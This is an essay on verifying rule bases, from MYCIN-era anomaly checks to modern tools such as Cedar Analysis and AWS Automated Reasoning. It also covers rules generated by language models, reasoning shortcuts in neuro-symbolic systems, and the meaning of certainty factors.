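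After each build, the system produces a quality report that flags conflicting rules, unused variables, unused values, and groups of rules with no variables in common. In AWS's example of an unused value, the type of leave can be parental, medical, bereavement or personal, but no rule mentions personal leave. CHECK tested for unused values in 1987. The report does not cover missing combinations of conditions. AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests*, an earlier version of the guide, told customers to look for those themselves. In the current version, customers find them when a test fails.

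For rules generated by a language model, a useful extra check is to flag groups of rules that share no variables. The model may call the same quantity `tenureMonths` in one rule and `monthsOfService` in another. The solver treats these as unrelated variables, so it will miss any conflict between the two rules.

Decision tables are the closest modern relatives of ONCOCIN's tables. Businesses use them for decisions such as loan approvals, with one rule per row or column. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) describes a checker for tables in DMN, a standard notation, built on the software company Camunda's open-source editor. The checker finds missing rules and overlapping rules, which are redundant if their outputs agree and in conflict if they differ. The test tables came from decision trees, so they had no overlaps or gaps until the researchers introduced some. Finding missing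 rules took under two seconds except in tables with seven columns and 1,000 to 1,500 rules. Finding overlaps took longer.

Commercial products offer similar functions. Progress's *Analyze rules* explains that the company's rule editor, Corticon, highlights conflicting columns in pink. Progress also suggests asking its AI assistant what other conditions a table might need to cover. The assistant's answers come with no guarantee, but they address a weakness of COVER, which was poor at finding gaps involving conditions that no rule had connected.

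| Tool | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing rules | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Analysis | permits with no effect | permits that a forbid always overrides | cannot occur between policies | actions for which every request fails | small policy sets, 45 to 134 milliseconds |
| Automated Reasoning checks | unused variables and values | yes | not in the quality report | unused values; otherwise left to tests | source documents of up to 50,000 characters |
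| DMN checker (2016) | overlapping rules | overlapping rules | does not arise within one table | yes | up to about 1,500 rules, usually under 2 seconds for missing rules |

### What language models produce

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a program that uses language models to write knowledge bases in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program starts from a topic such as Plato and prompts the model for related concepts and the relations between them. It repeats this for each new concept, down to a chosen depth, and saves the answers as Prolog statements.

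Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. For each topic, they took ten random lines from each model's file of about 300 and compared them with encyclopedias and academic sources. Of the 250 lines checked per model, Claude had two errors (99.2 percent correct) and GPT-4.1 had one (99.6 percent correct). These figures probably slightly overstate the models' factual accuracy, since some of the lines were program utilities rather than claims about the world.

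A second test compared 76 of GPT-4.1's facts with the public database Wikidata. Only 36 matched at first, mostly because the program looked up the wrong entry, such as a film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After correction, 60 of the 62 facts that could be compared were right, or 96.8 percent. That is still good, but the 3 percent error rate is several times that of the manual test, although two errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

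Garrido-Merchán and Puente also loaded 25 more files into a Prolog engine and ran a simple query on each without errors, which shows that the syntax is valid. They did not run the older checks for conflicts or gaps. The conflict check would have had few rules to compare, because the files consist mainly of facts rather than if-then rules. Positive facts alone never contradict each other. For example, a solver will report a conflict between two birth years for the same philosopher only if someone has declared that a person has just one.

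*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a system closer to a traditional rule base. It is meant to produce driving rules from goals stated in ordinary language. A language model lists conditions that would achieve a goal, merges overlapping ones, and translates them into logic. It also judges which conditions are necessary and which sets of them are sufficient. A second stage is then meant to check the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and violations of safety properties.

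The researchers tested only the first stage, using GPT-4o mini and two driving scenarios, and left automated conflict detection with a solver for future work. The model had to reason from a fixed list of German traffic rules and physical principles. The researchers had used ChatGPT to extend that list.

For merging into heavy traffic, the model generated eight conditions and reduced them to four: control of the vehicle, a suitable speed, enough distance from other vehicles, and traffic that allows a merge. When asked about each condition separately, it classified only the first two as necessary. But according to its answers about removing conditions, the merge would be impossible without any one of the four, which means that all four are necessary. The two sets of answers contradict each other, and a consistency check would have caught this. Rehan and colleagues instead take the difference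 as a sign that conditions can become indispensable in combination, but each of the "necessary sets" they list contains a single condition.

The other scenario, holding a constant speed on a highway, produced a different kind of error. The model gave two sets of conditions, each as sufficient. Both required control of the vehicle, a legal speed and enough grip. The first also required that there be no obstacles, while the second added only that traffic did not change suddenly. The rules are consistent, but the second set allows a car to hold its speed with an obstacle in the road.

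### Consistent but false

A faulty version of the robot shows how far this can go. Suppose a language model swaps the two commands and writes these rules:

1. `person_ahead` → `obstacle`
2. `obstacle` → `go`
3. `path_clear` → `stop`
4. not `person_ahead` and not `path_clear` → `stop`

If the two inputs never occur together, this rule base has no conflicts, missing rules, redundant rules or loops, so it passes all four checks even though the robot drives at people. The solver finds the fault only if the builders have also declared `person_ahead` and `go` a forbidden combination. A single test case with a person ahead would also find it.

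Subtler changes than a swap can also cause such errors. One of Rehan and colleagues' generated rules is that if traffic is not dense, a vehicle has safe distances in front and behind. The accompanying explanation is only that safe distances *can* be maintained, so the translation into logic has turned a possibility into a fact. Another rule is that a vehicle with safe distances that does not change lanes does not collide. Together, the two rules imply that when traffic is not dense, a vehicle that stays in its lane never collides. A conflict check will not flag these rules unless another rule describes a collision in those circumstances.

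A missing exception is harder to notice. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used OpenAI's o1 to translate the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance program, for an SMT solver. One resulting rule makes a household ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. But the hearing decision in their appendix lists exceptions for households with an elderly or disabled member and for some that qualify through other programs. The printed rule includes neither exception, so on its own it would wrongly reject a disabled person whose income is over the limit.

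Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did not design their evaluation to find this. They took the agency's explanations in 50 real cases and made a copy of each with the decision reversed. The solver had to accept the originals and reject the copies, and its overall accuracy was 0.977. In the example they describe in detail, o1 translated the law and the agency's explanation into the same formula, so reversing the decision would cause a contradiction even if the formula misstated the law. They acknowledge that their rules do not completely represent the law.

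The anomaly checks are good at catching rules that conflict, rules that can never apply, and combinations of existing conditions that no rule covers. They don't catch a wrong threshold, a reversed conclusion or an omitted exception unless another rule or a declared constraint happens to contradict it. The hardest error to catch is a missing variable, because no rule can express a distinction that depends on it. AWS gives the example of a student who claims that homework can be late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid.

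A solver can do more if it has something independent to check the rules against. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies. The system first builds a target from the requirements, which states the requests the policy must allow and the limits on what it may allow. The model then proposes a policy, and the solver returns any request on which the policy violates the target. The final policy was equivalent to an independently prepared one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

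The target depends on how someone reads the requirements. In one example, a musician wants to let her band members download an album. If the system represents "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download it. In the run that Vatsa and colleagues describe, AutoCedar avoided this mistake by recording which band an album belongs to. They stress that no later check could have detected the wrong reading, so a reviewer has to catch it when approving the vocabulary.

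### Who reviews the rules?

Builders of expert systems complained of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" because getting knowledge out of experts and into rules was slow. Language models have made the writing very cheap. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that generating about 25,000 facts on a topic takes about an hour and costs $10.50, and that generating about 750,000 takes 30 hours and costs $325.

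Reviewing 25,000 facts would take an expert about 417 hours at one minute per fact. Between 100 and 200 of them would be false at the error rates in the manual test, and about 800 at the rate in the Wikidata test. The expert could estimate the number of false facts from a random sample, but would not know which of the unchecked facts were false. Such errors may be acceptable in a reference work on Plato, but they make the facts a poor basis for proving that something never happens.

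People are not necessarily good at the review either. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked participants to review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, participants were right 39 percent of the time without help and 93 percent of the time with a tool that computed which requests a policy allowed and displayed them in readable form. Judging what a rule does seems much easier than working it out from the text.

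They also tested whether language models understood such policies. A model had to explain a policy in words and then, in a fresh session, rebuild it from the explanation. Over 587 policies, most of the reasoning models produced an equivalent policy 86 to 94 percent of the time, although one did so only 36 percent of the time. But when asked whether particular requests would be allowed, the reasoning models were right only 59 to 68 percent of the time, and guessing would have given about 50. The models were from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a fluent explanation did not prove that a model could predict what the policy would do.

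Since February 2026, AWS's system has linked generated rules to the passages they came from, according to its *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). These links should help a reviewer spot an omitted exception if it appears in the linked passage. In June, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that changes a policy automatically until it passes the customer's tests. This saves work, but if no test covers an exception, the revised policy can pass every test and still lack it.

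So the bottleneck seems to have moved from writing rules to reviewing them, at least where every rule needs to be right. The review task may also have become narrower. In AutoCedar, the reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves one short condition at a time, next to the sentence it came from, and the solver handles how the conditions combine. It is still unclear how much expert time generating rules saves overall, because neither Garrido-Merchán and Puente nor Rehan and colleagues measured how long an expert would need to review the generated rules, or compared that with the time needed to write them by hand.

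## What happens when a neural network supplies the facts?

When a neural network supplies the facts, a rule base can pass every check and still produce forbidden conclusions. The checks rely on certain combinations of facts never occurring, and nothing prevents a network from producing them. A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol even when the system gets every final answer right in training. This error is harder to notice, and the usual repairs for contradictory inputs do not remove it.

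### Inputs the builders ruled out

Programs such as KB-Reducer searched only the input cases that people had decided to allow. This was reasonable when people also supplied the facts. A doctor is unlikely to enter a patient as both male and pregnant, and a colleague who saw the entry would recognise it as a slip.

The robot's builders declared that `person_ahead` and `path_clear` never hold together, which is true of real corridors. But if separate detectors produce the two facts, both can fire on the same image, for instance when someone stands at the edge of the camera's view. The engine then derives both `stop` and `go`, a conflict that the solver had proved impossible under the declared constraint. The proof is valid, but it relied on the false assumption that the detectors would never report both facts together.

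The simplest repair is to test the facts against the declared forbidden combinations before any rule fires, and to halt the robot if they violate one. This test helps less if the detectors tend to err on the same images. Suppose 10,000 images show a person ahead. The person detector misses the person in 100 of them, and the path detector wrongly reports a clear path in 200. If the errors are independent, the person detector still reports the person in about 198 of those 200 images, so the test halts the robot in those cases and it drives at a person about twice. But bad light may cause both errors, so that the path looks clear in every image with a missed person. The test then catches only the 100 false reports of a clear path where the person was detected, and the robot drives at a person in the other 100. Two outputs computed from the same image are unlikely to be fully independent.

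The builders could instead set a priority, as Cedar does when a forbid overrides a permit, by changing rule 3 to "`path_clear` and not `person_ahead` → `go`". A solver can then prove that `person_ahead` and `go` never hold together, whatever the network outputs, so the proof no longer needs the assumption about the detectors. The change also causes some unnecessary stops, such as when the person detector fires on a poster.

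A third option is to build the constraint into the network, for example with a single output that must choose between "person", "clear" and "neither". More general methods differ in how strictly they enforce the rules. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), systems like DeepProbLog never give an answer that breaks the rules. Networks trained with semantic loss can break them, because they use the rules only during training. Logic Tensor Networks, which treat truth as a matter of degree, use the rules at run time but may still give an inconsistent output if the most likely facts violate the rules.

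Building the constraint into a single output also has a drawback, because it removes the warning that comes from two detectors contradicting each other. The output must take some value even when the image is doubtful, and that value may be "clear".

All three repairs deal with contradictions, so none of them helps when there is a person ahead and the network reports only `path_clear`. Better training would make occasional errors of this kind rarer, but some ways of training a hybrid make the network wrong about the same thing every time.

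### Right answers from wrong facts

When a hybrid learns only from final answers, as DeepProbLog can, the training does not determine what the intermediate facts mean. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the network sees images of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The rule is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every final answer right, so training on those answers would not correct it.

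| Digits in the images | Right answer | Digits the network reports | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gets every answer right even though the network misreads every digit. More training data of the same kind cannot help, because the table already covers every possible pair.

This is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gave the original formal definition, and Marconato and colleagues have since refined it. Let g be the true facts behind an input, α(g) the facts the network reports when g is true, and β(c) the answer that the rules give for facts c. Leaving aside networks that spread probability over several readings, α is a reasoning shortcut if:

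- α(g) differs from g for at least one g,
- the network is capable of learning α, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

With this definition, we can count shortcuts before training a network. A network that reads both digits together could map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. Two of the pairs have the answer 0 and two have the answer 1. A mapping fits the data perfectly if it maps every pair to one with the same answer. Each pair has two such options, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit. One of them is the intended reading and the other 15 are shortcuts.

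The number falls sharply if the same network reads each digit separately. There are then only four possible mappings for a digit, and only the intended one and the swap keep the answers right. If the task is to add the digits instead, the swap fails too, because 0 + 0 would come out as 2. So whether the symbols get their intended meaning depends on the rules, the network's design and the range of the training data.

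In general, if M different sets of facts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of mappings that fit by Mᴹ. Marconato and colleagues also show that if two different sets of facts lead to the same answer under the rules, and the network is flexible enough, even unlimited data cannot determine which set is meant. But if the count of shortcuts is zero, then under some further assumptions, which DeepProbLog satisfies on suitable tasks, any network that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended meanings.

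The robot example shows how a rule added to close a gap can let a network learn to report the wrong facts. Suppose the network reports at most one fact per image and is trained only on the correct command. With the three original rules, `stop` always requires `person_ahead` and `go` always requires `path_clear`, so the network can get the commands right only by reporting the right facts. But the builders later added the rule "not `person_ahead` and not `path_clear` → `stop`". The robot now stops both for a person and for other obstacles, such as a wall. A network can therefore learn to report nothing when the image shows a person, and the robot will still stop every time. By the formula, 2² = 4 mappings fit the data, and three of them are shortcuts.

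This does no harm until someone revises the rules. The builders might decide that the robot should creep forward when neither fact holds, so that it can push through a plastic curtain. The solver will confirm that `person_ahead` never leads to creeping. But a network that has learned the shortcut will still send the robot creeping towards people.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The best-known example comes from BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images, each labelled with the action the driver should take. In the simplified version that Marconato and colleagues use, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian still predicts every stop correctly.

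The network has to report three yes-or-no facts: green light, red light and pedestrian. Only one of their eight combinations, a green light with no red light and no pedestrian, leads to "go". The other seven lead to "stop". If every combination occurs in the training data and the network is flexible enough, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings from true facts to reported facts fit the stop and go labels perfectly. All but one of these mappings are shortcuts, and most are bizarre.

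A shortcut of this kind makes the system's explanations false. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log records a red light. The shortcut also makes it dangerous to change the rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the trained network in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross a red light in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. None of the four anomaly checks would find a fault in the new rule, because it is a sensible rule about red lights.

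The same problem affects proofs. A verifier might prove that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true, but if `pedestrian` stays false when people are in the road, the proof doesn't show that the car will stop for them. Some verification methods use a trained network's outputs to define terms like "pedestrian", and Marconato and colleagues warn that a wrongly grounded term changes the property being proved.

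They also point out that a shortcut leaves the final answers as accurate as before. If the rules never change, the road scenes resemble the training data, and nobody relies on the explanations, the shortcut may never cause an accident. These are strong assumptions for a safety-critical system, and builders usually add rules to hybrid systems because they want explanations and the freedom to revise the rules.

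Marconato and colleagues list about ten studies in which hybrids trained in the standard way learned shortcuts, but they consider it difficult to gauge how often this happens in real applications. Accuracy on the final task doesn't show whether a hybrid has learned a shortcut. The direct way to check is to label the true facts in some images and compare them with the network's output, but people often skip the labelling because it is expensive.

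Summary scores can mislead even when labels exist. One such score, collapse, is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible combinations of facts and p is the number the network ever reports. In the exclusive-or task, a network that reports "0, 0" for equal digits and "0, 1" for different ones uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The network that swaps the digits uses all four, so its collapse is zero, the same as a perfect network's.

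Without labels, builders can train several networks and compare the facts they output. If a task has many shortcuts, the networks will probably learn different ones and disagree. Agreement proves less, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

The rules can also be checked, and this check would fit naturally into the older list of anomalies. KB-Reducer already computed the minimal input cases for each conclusion. For the driving rules it would list two for "stop", {`pedestrian`} and {`red_light`}. When a conclusion has more than one case, the network can confuse the meanings of the facts. A modern tool, countrss, turns the definition of a shortcut into a logical formula and uses a solver to estimate how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network processes the parts of the input separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large.

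*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a procedure for the simpler problem of deciding whether a task has any shortcuts at all. It also proves that this problem is coNP-complete, so a shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but showing that there are none can take exponential time in the worst case. Short chains of rules kept the older checks fast in practice, but they do not prevent shortcuts, since the driving example has one with only a single rule.

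### What removes shortcuts, and at what cost

The obvious remedy is to label the facts as well as the answers, but in the worst case people have to label every combination of facts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method based on prototypes that needs fewer labels. People label a few examples of each fact, and the network classifies a new image by how close it lies to those examples in the network's internal representation. If the facts form well-separated clusters there, a single labelled example per fact can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling. Pedestrians in rain, in crowds and behind parked cars may not form a single cluster.

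The overview by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, collects results for these and other remedies. The last column gives the outcome on the driving images.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main limit | Removed all shortcuts on driving data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the facts | many annotated images | may need every combination | no |
| Prototypes | a few labelled examples per fact | facts must form separate clusters | no |
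| Inferring labels from the answer and the rules | no annotation | may infer the wrong facts | no |
| Encouraging varied outputs | very little | no guarantee | no |
| Training on several tasks | answers for every task | suitable tasks are hard to find | no result listed |
| Adding rules | expert time | some rules leave nothing to add | no result listed |
| Reconstructing the image from the facts | a larger network | cannot exclude swaps | no result listed |
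| Processing objects separately | a way to locate each object | input must divide into objects | no result listed |

Labelling and prototypes did remove all shortcuts from simpler benchmarks with handwritten digits and geometric shapes. The driving images are the benchmark in the table closest to a safety-critical application, and none of the four remedies with results there removed all the shortcuts.

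The forbidden combinations used to check expert systems can also constrain how a neural network is trained. If the builders declare that red and green lights never appear together and train the network under that constraint, it can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light in an image that also shows a green one. The training data must include such images, and the declaration must be true. Many junctions show a green light for one lane and a red light for another, so a declaration that ignores these cases would teach the network something false.

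Training on several tasks excludes mappings that fit one task but not another. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the training set has two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and the network learns from their sums, 9 and 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 still gets both sums right. It also correctly judges whether the first digit in each pair is larger, so adding that second task does not exclude the mapping.

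They then write that adding the product as a second task leaves only the intended reading, but this is wrong, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Adding the comparison as well would exclude the swap. Shortcuts are evidently easy to overlook even with four digits and two examples, which is a good reason to use a solver to find them.

Another approach is to identify which facts are affected by the shortcuts that remain. Ordinary hybrids tend to be very confident even about badly grounded facts. Bears (2024) trains 5 to 10 networks and rewards them for learning different shortcuts. In the driving task, one network might label every pedestrian a red light, and another might label every red light a pedestrian. Their averaged output is then uncertain about both but confident about green lights, on which all the networks agree. NeSyDM (2026) needs only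 one network, which fills in the facts step by step, and it identifies facts in unfamiliar data as accurately as bears or more accurately.

Both methods show the builders which facts to distrust, though neither removes a shortcut. People can then label the images where the networks are least certain, which takes fewer labels than choosing images as usual. For the robot, a warning about `person_ahead` would be a reason not to base any new rule on that fact until someone has checked what the network detects when it outputs it.

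### How reliable are current models at reading images?

Builders can also take the facts from a large model pretrained on huge numbers of captioned images. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that such training separates many everyday concepts, since captions mention pedestrians and red lights by name. That would make the shortcuts described above less likely, but the model can still misread an image.

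*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 percent.

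Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason longer helped much less with images than with text, presumably because reasoning cannot correct a detail the model misread at the start.

These figures overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Their results are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes that remain than for estimating how common they are. Even so, an error rate of 2 to 4 percent is four orders of magnitude higher than the one in a million that Bloomfield and Rushby mention for critical systems, and the selection of hard questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

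Other recent tests have also found weak perception, as *Humanity's First Exam* did. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions about images, chosen so that ordinary people can answer them reliably, and reports consistent weaknesses in current models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. The model misjudged something visible, such as which way an object faced, in 53 percent of them. In another 41 percent, it drew a wrong inference about something the image did not show, such as an object behind an obstacle. Only 5 percent were errors of logical reasoning.

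That last figure implies that a hybrid with flawless rules for all the logical reasoning in those tasks would avoid about one failure in twenty. The tasks were chosen to test vision, so the share would be higher in, say, tax law. But in a robot that has to find its way among people, the rules would take over logical reasoning, which models already do well.

People also get facts wrong. *FlowBench* (2026) asked about distances and positions in real images. On questions such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 percent of the time and people 87.2 percent. On questions such as how many objects are near something, the model was right 85.6 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

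People also made systematic mistakes. When movement in the scene had changed the order of objects by distance, they were right only 54 percent of the time, and every wrong answer had been correct before the movement. So a human operator's confirmation does not guarantee that a robot's facts are true, particularly in a changing scene.

One sensible response is to take fewer facts from images. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes a design for a factory robot that fastens screws. A vision model estimates the screw's thread size, with a confidence of 0.70 in the paper's example. The hole's thread size and material come from the company's design files, and a table gives the largest turning force permitted for that material. The planner checks every action against the rules before the robot moves.

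If the vision model misreads the thread, the planner will approve the wrong screw. But the robot also measures resistance as it turns the screw, and it aborts if the resistance rises too quickly. This measurement doesn't depend on the camera, so it can catch an error that no check on the symbols would find. Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose this design but report no measurements of how well it works.

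### Facts taken from text

In many hybrid systems, a language model reads a text and writes down the facts, and an ordinary inference engine applies the rules. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tried this on three tasks: deciding whether evidence is hearsay, whether a scientific method applies to a task, and whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The model first identifies the people and things in the text, then states which properties they have. Across eleven language models, the method did significantly better overall than showing a model a few examples and asking it for the decision. Part of the gain came from the inference engine, since structured prompts without it did worse.

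With the hearsay rule, the language model still has to determine what the evidence is meant to prove. A statement is hearsay if someone made it out of court and a party introduces it to prove that what it asserts is true. Suppose a witness repeats a neighbour's remark that the road was icy. The remark is hearsay if the lawyer wants to prove that the road was icy, but not if the lawyer only wants to prove that the neighbour was conscious and able to speak. Once the model has determined the purpose, applying the rule is trivial, but if the model gets the purpose wrong, the engine will correctly apply the rule to a false fact.

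The model can also cause errors by omitting facts. In the logic that Sadowski and Chudziak use, an omitted fact counts as unknown, but an unknown condition prevents a rule from firing just as a false one does. The system therefore gives the same result whether the model rejected a fact or overlooked it. If a rule excludes patients with a certain illness from a trial and the model overlooks that illness, the system would let the patient in. MYCIN would have prompted the doctor for the missing information.

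*RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses translated facts to check a language model's own answers. An expert writes rules, such as a ban on chewing gum in Singapore's railway stations and trains, and briefly defines their terms in ordinary language. A model then decides which terms apply. In the paper's example, Alex is chewing gum on a train when a jolt sends the gum onto a stranger's shirt. The system records that both people are on the train and that Alex was chewing gum, but marks as unknown whether the stranger was chewing gum.

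The method depends on both the translation and how much the rules cover. In the railway task, it raised the share of violations that the models detected by 15.7 to 50.2 percent. It caught nearly all the errors in 100 random comparisons of numbers. In a task about solving inequalities, where the experts' rules were incomplete, it caught only 52.2 percent of the wrong solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also use the rules to generate follow-up questions. Suppose a model answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Under the rule that multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the order, 151.2 would then have to be greater than 152. The system asks the model whether it is, and if the model answers no, its two answers contradict each other. Asking about the same comparison in a different form can expose a mistake that repeating the original question would not.

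Translating a text twice and comparing the results applies this idea more generally. If each translation were wrong 5 percent of the time and the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases. But an ambiguous sentence can cause the same error in both translations, just as bad light can cause errors in both of the robot's detectors. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) raise a similar objection to self-checks in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, arguing that sampling several answers and measuring their agreement carries over the same biases that produced the errors.

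Their own system, HAIMEDA, helps experts write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes anything, a logical check requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. This check is a run-time version of the old search for missing facts. After the model has written the text, HAIMEDA compares it with the source data, using exact comparison for dates, numbers and identifiers, and a measure of similarity in meaning for whole statements.

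HAIMEDA detected over 83 percent of the made-up dates, numbers and similar items, and 72 percent of the made-up statements. It sends cases it cannot resolve to the user for correction. Writing a report took 30 percent less time than before, so there was time for the confirmation step. But users see only the cases that the system passes on to them. It missed more than a quarter of the made-up statements, and an expert would find those only by checking the whole report against the sources.

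Researchers can also estimate when a language model's reading of a rule is trustworthy. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether a robot's plan complied with a rule in ordinary language. A model checker, a program that examines every possible course of a plan, tested the same plan against a formal version of the rule. They used the comparison to train a small network to predict whether the two verdicts agree. In four areas, including simulated driving and aerial navigation, the resulting system judged compliance correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

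In this work, a plan counts as "safe" if the language model and the model checker agree about it, even if they agree that it breaks the rule. The system also gives a probability that its verdict is correct, but this probability holds only for plans and rules similar to those used to calibrate it. Yang and colleagues built the method because formal rules are hard to write, but it still needs a starting set of them to learn from, and someone must check that each one means the same as its ordinary-language version.

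## Can rules be checked when their inputs are uncertain?

A program can check rules with uncertain inputs if the uncertainty has an exact meaning. MYCIN attached numbers to its rules, but its builders never settled what the numbers meant, and the usual definitions of redundancy and conflict do not fit such rules. Probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems attach probabilities to the facts and keep the rules exact, so the usual checks for redundancy and conflict work again. A program can also compute the probability of each conclusion, but the accuracy of the result depends on the neural network's probabilities and the assumptions about how the facts depend on one another.

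### MYCIN's certainty factors

Medical evidence rarely proves a diagnosis, so MYCIN's builders gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. The factor is positive if the evidence raises belief in the conclusion and negative if it lowers that belief. When two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them into x + y(1 − x). Two factors of 0.6 therefore give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

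If one certainty factor for a conclusion is positive and the other negative, MYCIN adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. Along a chain of rules it multiplies the factors, counting a negative factor for an intermediate conclusion as zero. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) gives a non-medical example. Liking parties is evidence that someone is an extrovert, with a factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips is evidence against it, with a factor of −0.5. Together they give (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If being an extrovert is evidence that someone does social work, with a factor of 0.4, the factor for social work is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

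MYCIN's formula for combining two supporting rules overstates certainty when both rules rely on the same evidence. Suppose someone enters one rule twice in slightly different words, each time with a certainty factor of 0.6. The evidence justifies only 0.6, but MYCIN calculates 0.84, and a third copy would raise this to 0.936.

### What the numbers could mean

MYCIN's builders defended certainty factors by showing that the system performed as well as experts. That is a reasonable argument for using the system, but it does not explain what a certainty factor of 0.6 means. They also defined the factors in terms of probability, as the share of the remaining doubt that supporting evidence removes, or the share of the existing belief that opposing evidence removes.

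Heckerman shows that this definition violates the builders' requirement that the order of the evidence should not matter. For example, a hypothesis might start with a probability of 0.4, with one piece of evidence that has a factor of 0.7 and another that has a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

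He therefore started from the requirements and derived which quantities could satisfy them. Each must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by λ. MYCIN's formula for combining two rules matches this multiplication exactly if a positive certainty factor stands for 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.6 then means a ratio of 2.5. Two such ratios multiply to 6.25, and 1 − 1/6.25 is 0.84, which is also what MYCIN's formula gives for two factors of 0.6.

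On this reading, a certainty factor measures a change in belief, not a probability. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, evidence with a combined factor of 0.84 raises the probability only to about 6 percent. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 1986) criticises AI researchers for confusing changes in belief with probabilities.

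MYCIN's formula for chains of rules has no such reading, because its rules had no number for what follows when a condition is false. If all we know about someone is that they like solo backpacking, MYCIN gives a certainty factor of 0 for social work. But if not being an extrovert counts against social work with a factor of −0.4, the factor should be −0.2.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is also correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman proves that the builders' requirements imply this assumption for every rule base that uses certainty factors.

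### Why uncertain rules are not modular

Builders of expert systems liked rules because they could add or delete one without rewriting the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) separate two meanings of this claim in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*. The first is that the program still runs after the change, which is true of any rule base. The second is that the other rules are still correct, which is true of exact rules but almost never of uncertain ones. For example, the exact rule that parallel lines do not intersect stays true whatever else the rule base contains.

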